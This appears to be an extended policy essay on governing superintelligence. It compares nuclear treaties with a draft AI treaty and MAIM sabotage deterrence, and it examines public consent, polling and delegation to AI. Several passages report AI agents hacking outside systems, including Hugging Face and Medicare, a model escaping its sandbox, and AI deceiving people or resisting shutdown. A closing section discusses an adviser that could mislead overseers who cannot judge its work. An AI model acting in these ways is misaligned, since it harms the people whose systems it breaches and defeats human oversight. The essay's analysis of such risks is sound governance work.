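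During the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared but missed a secret bomb programme, part of which was at a site they inspected. The agency obtained wider rights to look for undeclared work only after the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme. An AI agency would need those rights from the start, because a company or government that wanted to cheat would be unlikely to declare the data centre it was using.

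### Why one nuclear plan failed and another held

The first attempt to put nuclear technology under international control was much more ambitious. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. No country could use a veto to escape punishment. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working.

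The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with the bombs destroyed before the controls were set up. It also refused to give up its veto because it expected other countries to outvote it. The plan failed in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Stalin might have rejected any plan, because his scientists were already working on a bomb. But Baruch's version would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its research while the United States still had a monopoly on the bomb. China could see an AI plan in much the same way if it froze America's lead and sent inspectors to China.

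The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 1970. The United States and the Soviet Union supported it despite the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament.

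President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Today there are nine, including Israel, India and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea, which left it. Most people would still call the treaty a success. But Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built outside an agreement would be as dangerous as an all-out nuclear war. If they are right, even one such case would mean an AI treaty had failed.

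### Chips, software and uranium

AI chips resemble uranium in some useful ways. Scher and colleagues note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the processors' finest patterns. A data centre with 100,000 top-end chips is also hard to hide because it is large and uses a huge amount of electricity.

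Inspectors can identify bomb-grade uranium by analysing a sample, but the same AI chip can run an old chatbot in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon, so they would have to check what chips were doing as well as where they were. Thieves also have to remove uranium to steal it, whereas they can copy a trained model, which is just a very large file, and leave the original in place.

The hardest difference between AI and nuclear weapons to deal with is that reaching a given level of AI ability takes fewer chips every year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation required falls by two-thirds annually. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years and 140 in six. They think intelligence services can easily find 100,000 chips in one place, but aren't sure about 1,000, and expect it to be quite difficult below 100. The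 amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't shrink like this, so nuclear inspectors have never faced the same problem.

### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty intended to solve this problem by restricting research as well as chips. OpenAI's authority would supervise the companies building superintelligence, whereas the treaty would stop them, possibly for decades. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model against that definition, so the treaty bases its limits on training compute instead.

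| Training run | Rule in the November 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approved methods only, with written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned, with the same possible exemptions |

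The upper limit is a hundredth of the level at which California's disclosure law begins to apply. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the upper limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but developers couldn't train new ones on that scale.

The treaty's next step is to find the chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into a declared building, or declare the building it was already in. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. That many chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A hidden group of 160 could reach 10²⁴ in about ten weeks, so the treaty has to cover even fairly small clusters.

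Members would also track new chips from the factory onwards and normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the treaty. This would give countries a reason to join, as access to civilian nuclear technology did. Inspectors would check that chips in declared buildings were running permitted models and not training forbidden ones.

The most unusual part of the treaty would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across scattered computers, and on more efficient AI chips. Officials would classify this research as either monitored or prohibited. Work on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, could continue. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and governments could keep track of where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so monitoring researchers is more practical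 than it sounds.

Some supporters of restricting research admit that it is normally a bad idea, but the alternative is to let the computing limits become weaker every year. A single discovery can also weaken them suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of about seven.

Keeping ideas secret is harder than guarding chips. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, and the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the government could block the article.

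### Who would run the treaty

The United States and China would initially be the only members of the treaty's Executive Council, which could add others later. Both would have to agree on the council's decisions, and either could veto a decision by the treaty's technical staff. In an emergency, the head of the staff could change the computing limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other countries could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore them and adopt its own without those countries' consent.

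A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could order an inspection, and the country would have to let the inspectors in within 24 hours. If the country had broken the treaty, the council could call for sanctions or demand that it give up chips. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. That member would have to explain the attack publicly and stop once the danger had passed, and the other members would agree in advance not to retaliate. A country leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

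These rules have a serious flaw, because an inspection needs the agreement of both the United States and China, so either country could block inspections on its own territory. Baruch wanted to abolish this kind of veto, but neither country is likely to join without it. Each government could still learn of the other's violations from spies and from whistleblowers who seek asylum abroad. But if the veto then blocked a joint response, the government that discovered the violation would have to act alone or do nothing.

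The draft is also already dated. It concentrates on training because the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem capable of doing much AI research. Models now do a growing share of this research at the leading companies, so a treaty signed today would also have to restrict what people do with existing models. Scher and colleagues warned that this would require more intrusive controls. They also conceded that governments weren't willing to sign, and that the agreement would make the United States give up its lead.

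### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an approach that could begin without a treaty. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang is the founder of the data company Scale AI.

The argument is that a government would have good reason to sabotage the project of a rival that was close to building superintelligence. The rival might dominate everyone else if it kept control of the superintelligence, and everyone might die if it lost control. The government would start with secret interference, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally use bombs or missiles. If each side expects this, neither gains much by racing ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best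 Option*, compare such sabotage with American efforts to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons, since in both cases the attack comes before the rival has the weapon.

A threat of this kind needs a red line, a stated activity that would trigger an attack. Hendrycks suggests setting it at fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that companies could approach that line gradually, handing a little more research to AI each month, so that no single step would seem to justify an attack. A foreign government would also have to detect the change from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than supporters of the plan admit.

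Sabotage might also fail to stop the project. If an attacker corrupted a training run, the developer could go back to an earlier saved copy. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. The MIRI essay describes war games in which the American and Chinese players kept building AI while repeatedly sabotaging each other's projects.

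A rough calculation shows why a delay may not be enough of a threat. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, would lose 10 if saboteurs wrecked its project, and gets 0 if it gives up. If sabotage succeeds with probability s, racing is worth

(1 − s) × 100 − s × 10.

The project's expected payoff is above zero unless s, the chance that the rival wrecks it, is greater than about 91 percent. If the rival could also do a further 90 units of damage when it wrecked the project, a 50 percent chance would be enough to deter the government. But to do that much damage, the rival would probably have to attack things other than AI, such as power stations or military bases, and that could start a war. A government that feared losing control of its own superintelligence would value winning less, so weaker threats would deter it.

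Better defences could make the situation more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a missile strike would be the only credible threat left. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that most past sabotage happened during wars, and questions whether leaders would destroy a data centre in peacetime.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger of conflict comes from the race itself. Governments will want to sabotage a frightening rival whether or not anyone has planned for sabotage, and an agreed series of warnings is safer than a surprise attack. They also argue that red lines needn't be exact. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no one has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.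 Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated AI research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react.

The argument about the race is persuasive and is a reason for rivals to discuss their red lines now. The power grid example is less convincing. An attack that turned off the lights across America would be obvious within minutes, but a company could automate its research without anyone outside noticing.

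Wildeford rejects the plan in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and he and Oscar Delaney have questioned whether either side could gain a decisive lead when the two are only months apart. Mazarr would replace threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, reassurance and greater resilience, as he proposes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

Deterrence also lets whichever countries can attack a data centre choose the limit. They might choose a reasonable one, but countries such as Kenya and Uruguay would have no part in the decision.

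### What countries had agreed by December 2026

Governments talked about AI a great deal in the autumn of 2026, but they took on few duties.

| Event | Who took part | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration that AI must stay under human control, 21 September | 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway | Nothing specific; it states an aim |
| Security Council briefing, 23 September | The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face | Nothing; they made requests |
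| Incident channel and AI dialogue, announced 25 September | The United States and China | Both must set up the channel and hold talks |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts, with no deadlines |
| Call for a global framework within a year, 23 November | UN Secretary-General António Guterres | Nothing; it sets a goal |
| Proposed compact for the G20 | Britain | Nothing unless the members adopt it |

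*Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) describes the September meetings. On Monday, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", and the 22 countries adopted their declaration. On Tuesday, Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On Wednesday, Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council alongside Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents had hacked in July.

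In *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Altman told the council no level of catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable. Taken literally, that would rule out OpenAI's own work, because nobody can show that the risk is zero. His requests were more practical. He asked for international standards, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for governments and companies to share them. He also repeated OpenAI's position that AI companies shouldn't make the most important decisions alone. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for a slower pace.

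Agreement between the United States and China matters most, because they lead the field and could make almost any wider treaty work or fail. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit between Trump and Xi Jinping ended without a formal agreement on AI. The two governments announced a new channel for incidents, but it doesn't limit what either country may build, and they didn't use the same name for it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the White House announcing a channel for "SI incidents" and the Chinese government announcing one for "AI incidents".

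A hotline can still prevent a disaster. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. If an American AI agent escaped into Chinese computers, a quick call could persuade Beijing that it was an accident and not an attack. But a hotline only works if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

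The Paris Call promises more, but the countries and companies it most needs have not signed it. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Call sets no common limit on risk, and each signatory can decide for itself when outside testing is "appropriate".

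Guterres wants the global framework to have independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading. The G20 compact that Britain has suggested would bring the United States and China into the same agreement. But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations aren't legally binding, so Trump could block the compact, or sign it and later ignore it.

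In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay doesn't commit China to anything, and a government can publish warnings while its companies race to advance AI, but it weakens the claim that China would never consider a limit. Xi also said during his visit to Washington that AI must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

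### Should countries without frontier companies have a vote?

Countries without frontier AI companies share the risk of extinction, but their governments had no part in the White House accord or in the companies' plans for a standards body. Görgen complains that the companies that failed to contain their own agents are now designing the rules for reporting incidents. Days after telling Australia about the Medicare intrusion, OpenAI published a list of incidents that left it out.

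Whaling shows that countries that profit from an activity can be poor judges of how much of it is safe, and that outsiders can help set better limits. Whaling countries created the International Whaling Commission to set catch limits, but for years they set them too high, and blue whales nearly disappeared. In 1982, after many countries with no whaling industry had joined, the commission voted to suspend all commercial whaling.

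An international vote may not bind the countries that disagree with it. Norway objected to the International Whaling Commission's suspension of commercial whaling and still hunts whales. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. If most of the world voted against a training run in Texas, the American government could also ignore the result.

Countries also disagree about how to count votes. One vote per country would give Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same power as India, with more than 1.4 billion, while voting by population would give India and China together more than a third of the votes. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has a better rule. Two-thirds of its members can tighten existing limits for everyone, but only if they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed ones. An AI treaty could similarly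 require a majority of the countries with frontier AI companies and a majority of those without them to agree before any limit is loosened.

Countries without frontier companies would not necessarily vote for caution. A country where many people die of treatable diseases might accept more risk to get better medicine sooner, and it would have as much right to argue for speed as a richer country has to argue for delay. A government might also trade its vote for aid or cheap access to AI, or vote without asking its people.

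These countries have some power even without a formal vote. Aguirre wants every country to keep AI companies out of its market if they can't meet basic safety requirements. One small country could do little this way, but a large group could cut off much of a company's revenue. They still couldn't stop a company from training a model for its own use, so controlling market access is a weak substitute for having a say in the limit.

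### Too slow, captured or too powerful

Arms-control treaties can take a long time. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991. That would be far too long for AI. But countries can act quickly after a fright. In April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing about the explosion at Chernobyl until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Within five months, countries agreed on a convention that requires governments to notify other countries of a nuclear accident that could affect them.

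A similar rule for AI would be a good start. It wouldn't require anyone to define superintelligence or give up a lead in AI. Under such a rule, the American government would have had to warn Australia about the Medicare intrusion as soon as it knew. Companies would also have to report such incidents to their own governments so that officials could pass the information on.

An international body can also become dependent on its most powerful members. In 2002 the United States wanted to remove José Bustani, the Brazilian head of the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. The United States provided more than a fifth of the organisation's budget, and other members feared it might stop paying. Members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

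The draft AI treaty would be even more exposed to this kind of pressure. The United States and China would provide the technical body's whole regular budget and have the power to appoint and recall its head. The IAEA spreads control more widely, through a 35-country board on which no member has a veto. A similar board would give other countries real influence, but the United States and China might trust it less with their companies' secrets.

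The opposite fear is that a global authority would become too powerful to resist. A body that tracks every large group of chips, questions researchers and can authorise an attack on a data centre would be useful to a tyrant. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse some of these powers, but argue that doing nothing is worse because between one and ten people might then control superintelligence. That risk is a good reason to restrain those people, but it doesn't show that two governments should write the rules for everyone else.

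One safeguard is to let the authority stop dangerous projects but forbid it to build its own AI. Its leaders could then delay a technology, perhaps unfairly, but couldn't use superintelligence to rule. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once they had created a single, globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. That project would be the kind of monopoly Ball worries about.

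## Giving the public a say

The United States and China could sign a treaty that binds more than 8 billion people without consulting any of them. A surgeon who is certain an operation will help still needs the patient's agreement, because the patient bears the risk. By the same reasoning, if a training run could kill everyone, everyone should have a say in whether to accept that risk. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) notes that prominent researchers consider it impermissible to develop superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent.

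Nobody can get consent to superintelligence from each person separately. A patient can refuse surgery, but someone who refuses superintelligence still has to live with it if others build it. If everyone had a veto, one refusal would stop the project. Waiting also harms people who haven't agreed to it, such as those with incurable diseases. So consent has to be collective, through a procedure that people have reason to accept even when the decision goes against them.

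### What the public is owed

The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that being affected wasn't enough to earn someone a say. If four men propose to the same woman, her choice affects all of them deeply, but they don't get to vote on whom she marries. An AI company could likewise argue that its research is its own business. But the woman's right to choose a husband doesn't include a right to endanger the other three, and a company that risks other people's lives has a much weaker claim to decide alone.

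Rost compares two philosophers' views of what giving the public a say requires. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, so those in power must give reasons that citizens can follow and accept. A company couldn't justify a limit to people who own no shares in it by saying that the limit keeps the company ahead. Jürgen Habermas thought a law had to come out of open discussion among free and equal citizens. If a wise committee wrote an excellent limit in secret and then explained it clearly, the limit might satisfy Rawls, but it wouldn't satisfy Habermas.

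There is also a practical reason to ask people soon. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a post for OpenAI's blog, Ball (2026) argues that AI may soon let rulers do without soldiers, officials and taxpayers. People could then lose their power even if they still voted, and if they waited until then to demand a say, they might have no leverage to get one.

### The case for expert rule

Plato compared democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned to navigate. The contemporary philosopher Jason Brennan similarly argues that restricting who takes part in politics is justified because voters know too little. Most people do know little about frontier models. In *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey by the American public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, just under half of adults correctly judged AI's ability to deceive people.

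David Estlund calls the step from "she knows more" to "she should be in charge" the expert/boss fallacy. Dutch engineers understood the sea best, but that gave them no right to choose the height of the dykes. Robert Dahl argued that rule by the wise would require extraordinary knowledge and virtue, which no group has shown it has.

The public may not want to make every decision itself. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, the most popular answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth. People can consent to let experts decide, but the public then needs a way to take that power back.

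### Four ways to ask

| Method | Who takes part | What they learn first | Whether the result binds anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections and ordinary laws | Every eligible citizen who votes | Whatever candidates, campaigners and the media tell them | Yes, once legislators pass a law |
| Opinion polls | Usually 1,000 to 2,000 people, drawn at random or from volunteers | Often a sentence or two | No |
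| Citizens' assemblies | Usually 50 to 200 people, chosen by lot | Days of evidence and argument | Only if a government commits itself in advance |
| Company consultations | People whom the company or its partners recruit | Material that the organisers choose | Only if the company decides to act on it |

Elections reach the most people and have the most force, but voters choose candidates, not policies. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from late September in which 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Someone who wants a strict limit has no obvious party to vote for, and may care more about taxes or abortion. Elections also come at fixed times. If a company approached a dangerous capability threshold in early 2027, Americans would have to wait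 until November 2028 for the next general election to Congress.

### What companies have tried

In May 2023, OpenAI wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI. Three days later, it offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in how they could do this, and nearly 1,000 teams applied.

One of the winning teams asked more than 1,500 Americans online how AI should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars. GPT-4 turned their points of agreement into draft policies, which experts and members of the public revised before a final vote. Between 75 and 81 percent of people supported the resulting policies. The process could take as little as two weeks and cost about $10,000. Another team asked 500 Americans which values should guide ChatGPT when it answers hard personal questions, such as one about abortion. About 89 percent thought the outcome was fair,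 even if other people's values were chosen.

In an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic trained a model on rules chosen by members of the public. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to recruit about 1,000 Americans, who proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. Researchers turned the popular ones into a constitution, the list of principles that Anthropic uses in training. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own version, but it put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The resulting model did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's version, and showed less social bias.

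Large groups can evidently agree on rules for AI quickly and cheaply. But these people were asked how a chatbot should behave, not how capable it should become. The companies also chose which results to use. Anthropic later drew on the experiment to add a principle on disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, but otherwise kept most of its own text.

Anthropic consulted the public again in 2026. According to oracore.dev's summary of the June results, Americans wanted cures and everyday help from AI but worried about job losses, dependency and misinformation. Such findings can help a company decide what to build, but the consultation doesn't give anyone outside the company a vote on whether to build it.

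### Citizens' assemblies

Organisers choose the members of a citizens' assembly by lot, adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population. Members then hear from experts and campaigners before they vote. In 2016 and 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair spent five weekends on abortion, and 64 percent of those voting recommended allowing it without restriction as to reason. Parliament called a referendum, and in May 2018 about 66 percent of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban. The assembly helped politicians take up a question they had avoided for years, but changing the law required the referendum.

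In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the climate proposals of a citizens' assembly of 150 people "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. An assembly on superintelligence would need a firmer promise, such as a guaranteed vote on its proposals in the legislature.

Assemblies on AI have had narrower tasks than deciding the safe limits of superintelligence. In 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and companies including Meta, Oracle and PayPal set up a forum for members of the public to discuss AI agents. Such forums can influence how companies design their products, but the companies are free to ignore the advice.

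A cheaper method is to survey people after giving them a briefing and arguments on both sides. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), a research group at the University of Maryland, did this with 1,202 American adults in summer 2025. The briefing included the views of experts who fear that highly autonomous AI could become uncontrollable, and of others who disagree. Participants were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five proposals for domestic regulation. Their support should carry more weight than answers given on the spot, because they had seen the opposing arguments first.

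An assembly is too small to measure opinion precisely. With 100 members, chance could shift the result by ten percentage points, so a vote of 55 to 45 wouldn't show what most people would think after hearing the same evidence. Most people invited decline, and those who accept may be unusually interested in politics. AI companies hold much of the best evidence on superintelligence, so members would need access to confidential tests or would have to trust someone who had seen them.

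### What polls on superintelligence have found

The Future of Life Institute published Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey with its Statement on Superintelligence. Interviewers questioned 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October. They described superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks" and mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks.

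According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30 percent of respondents thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Another 34 percent wanted developers to proceed only after confirming they could make it safe and control it. A further 16 percent would let companies develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Bryson Gillette classed another 16 percent as ambiguous.

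*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that only 5 percent chose "as quickly as possible". In a statement that Hardin reproduced, Tegmark turned this into "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But his 95 percent includes the roughly 11 percent who were content with normal business, and everyone who gave an ambiguous answer or was unsure. A more accurate summary is that about two-thirds opposed building superintelligence under the conditions of 2025.

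People who did well on the survey's quiz about AI were more worried. Among high scorers, 79 percent thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of low scorers. But the quiz gave points for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so people who had heard about those dangers would score higher. The gap is therefore weak evidence that fear comes from knowledge. Among people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 46 percent supported unrestricted development, one of the highest figures for any group.

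Polls in 2026 also found majorities in favor of caution. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of a June survey. Common Dreams reported on a September poll by Data for Progress about the bill Sanders drew up with Representative Greg Casar. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) covers a second Bryson Gillette survey, which defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything.

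| Pollster and date | Sample | Question, shortened | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | How should companies develop superhuman AI? | 30% never, 34% only once it is safe and controllable |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI for now and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
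| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 58% oppose |

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Someone can want to ban superintelligence and still want better AI, so this finding conflicts with the support for Sanders's bill less than it seems to.

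### Wording matters more than the margin of error

The margin of error shows how far a poll might be off because the pollster happened to reach some people and not others. For a simple random sample of 2,000 in which opinion splits evenly, it is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points. If pollsters repeated the survey many times, about 95 percent of the results would fall within 2.2 points of the answer they would get by asking everybody.

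The true margin of error is usually wider than the simple formula gives, because pollsters give extra weight to groups they reached too rarely, which makes the result less stable. AP-NORC reported a margin of 2.9 points for its 2,140 adults, although the simple formula gives 2.1. Bryson Gillette also weighted its 2025 sample but reported the simple formula's figure of 2.2 points. The calculation also assumes random selection, but the respondents in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) came from online panels that people choose to join.

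Changing the wording can have a much larger effect. The AI Policy Institute offered voters the option of a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's until research proved such systems safe. It described the ban in almost identical words each time but changed the alternative.

| Alternative to the ban | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
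| Compulsory safety measures for advanced models | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Support for the ban fell from 63 percent to 21 percent, a drop ten times the poll's margin of error of 4.2 points. The voters weren't necessarily inconsistent, since someone who prefers safety measures to a ban, and a ban to no rules, would answer this way. But a campaigner could truthfully cite the first figure and a company the second.

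Support for a similar idea was much higher when the same people only had to agree or disagree. Eighty-two percent agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they could show they controlled it. Respondents were given no drawbacks or alternative to weigh, and people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements.

People may also approve of policies that don't fit together. Bryson Gillette asked about several approaches to advanced AI separately. Among people who work in AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular, yet 52 percent supported unrestricted development, so some must have backed both. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 57 percent of 6,594 people thought AI was moving too fast, but 44 percent were optimistic about its future and 41 percent were pessimistic.

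Campaigners study how to use these effects. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that tested messages about AI risk. The most persuasive story began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved to the OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox, and ended with future catastrophes. AI companies can test their messages the same way, and they have more money to spread them.

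### What "strong public buy-in" could mean

The Statement on Superintelligence would keep its prohibition until there is "strong public buy-in", but it doesn't define the phrase. A government that adopted the condition would have to decide whose support counts, how much is enough and how long it remains valid.

Every poll above covers only Americans, and American adults make up about 3 percent of the world's population. Even within the United States, a poll of registered voters leaves out children, many immigrants and people who have given up on politics. Nobody can poll future generations. Even if Americans voted to accept a risk for themselves, that wouldn't show they have the right to impose it on people in other countries.

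The size of the majority required can decide the outcome. In 2005, 58 percent of voters in British Columbia backed a new voting system designed by a citizens' assembly, but the government required 60 percent, so the old system stayed. Suppose 30 percent of people would never accept superintelligence, as in the 2025 survey. A simple majority would then require approval from about 71 percent of everyone else, a 60 percent rule would require about 86 percent, and a two-thirds rule would require about 95 percent.

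Requiring a large majority in a public vote favours whatever policy applies if the vote falls short. If superintelligence stays illegal until 60 percent approve it, the requirement protects people who want caution, but if companies may continue until 60 percent vote to stop them, it protects the companies. A proposal to require "strong support" therefore means little unless it also specifies which policy applies without that support.

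Public opinion also changes. Gallup (2026) reports that American attitudes to AI cooled this year after improving for two years, especially among young adults. Several of the teams OpenAI funded found that opinions shifted even from day to day. Smaller changes may be noise. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share of people who saw too little regulation rose from 65 to 68 percent between two surveys a few months apart. With about 1,300 people in each survey, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 3.6 points.

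Random variation between polls would give an advantage to a company that can keep commissioning them. Suppose 48 percent of people support going ahead and the rule requires a poll of 2,000 to show more than 50 percent. One poll has about a 4 percent chance of passing by luck. If the company can commission ten polls and needs to pass only once, its chance rises to about 31 percent.

A stricter test could require supporters and opponents to agree on the question before anyone collects answers. A citizens' assembly would examine the evidence and publish its advice, and then the whole electorate would vote. Approval would cover only one capability threshold, so the next would need its own vote. A defeat would rule out another vote for two years. Because this process would be slow and expensive, it suits decisions to go ahead but not emergency halts. A well-funded campaign could still mislead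 people.

### Could AI systems set the limit?

If people struggle to judge the evidence, AI systems might help them. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that legislatures already hand decisions to bodies that know more than they do. Congress can't assess every drug itself, so it created an expert agency and controls it through administrative law, the rules that govern such agencies.

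Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must say so very clearly if it wants the agency to decide a question of great importance. The agency has to announce most new rules in advance and consider the public's comments. It also has to give its real reasons. A court can then check whether the agency looked at the evidence, even if the judges couldn't have made the decision themselves.

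Caputo thinks similar rules could work for AI. An AI system might research and propose the threshold at which a new model needs a full safety evaluation. It would follow clear instructions and explain its proposal, and an accountable person could still make the final decision. He suggests that people might set the most critical risk thresholds themselves, or let AI design them only under close supervision. This limit on delegation is sensible because those thresholds determine how much danger other people must accept.

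Rost doubts that these checks would work if an adviser were far more capable than its overseers. A central bank publishes its minutes, answers to legislators and has leaders whom politicians can replace, so if one check fails, the others still work. But all of them depend on outsiders who can tell good work from bad. Legislators can at least see whether inflation hit its target. If overseers couldn't judge the adviser's work, all the checks could fail together.

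Better tools for reading a model's internal workings might solve part of this problem. Rost distinguishes opacity, where people can't see the reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they can see all the reasoning but can't follow it. In the second case, an adviser's stated reasons are a weak safeguard, because a brilliant adviser could write a convincing defence of a terrible recommendation.

People rely on advice whose reasoning they can't follow if it has worked before, such as weather forecasts. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought an authority could be legitimate on roughly these grounds, if obeying it helped people do what they already had reason to do. But people can check forecasts against the weather every day, while an adviser on superintelligence would have few comparable cases behind it. Rost adds that the adviser might influence the measures people used to judge it.

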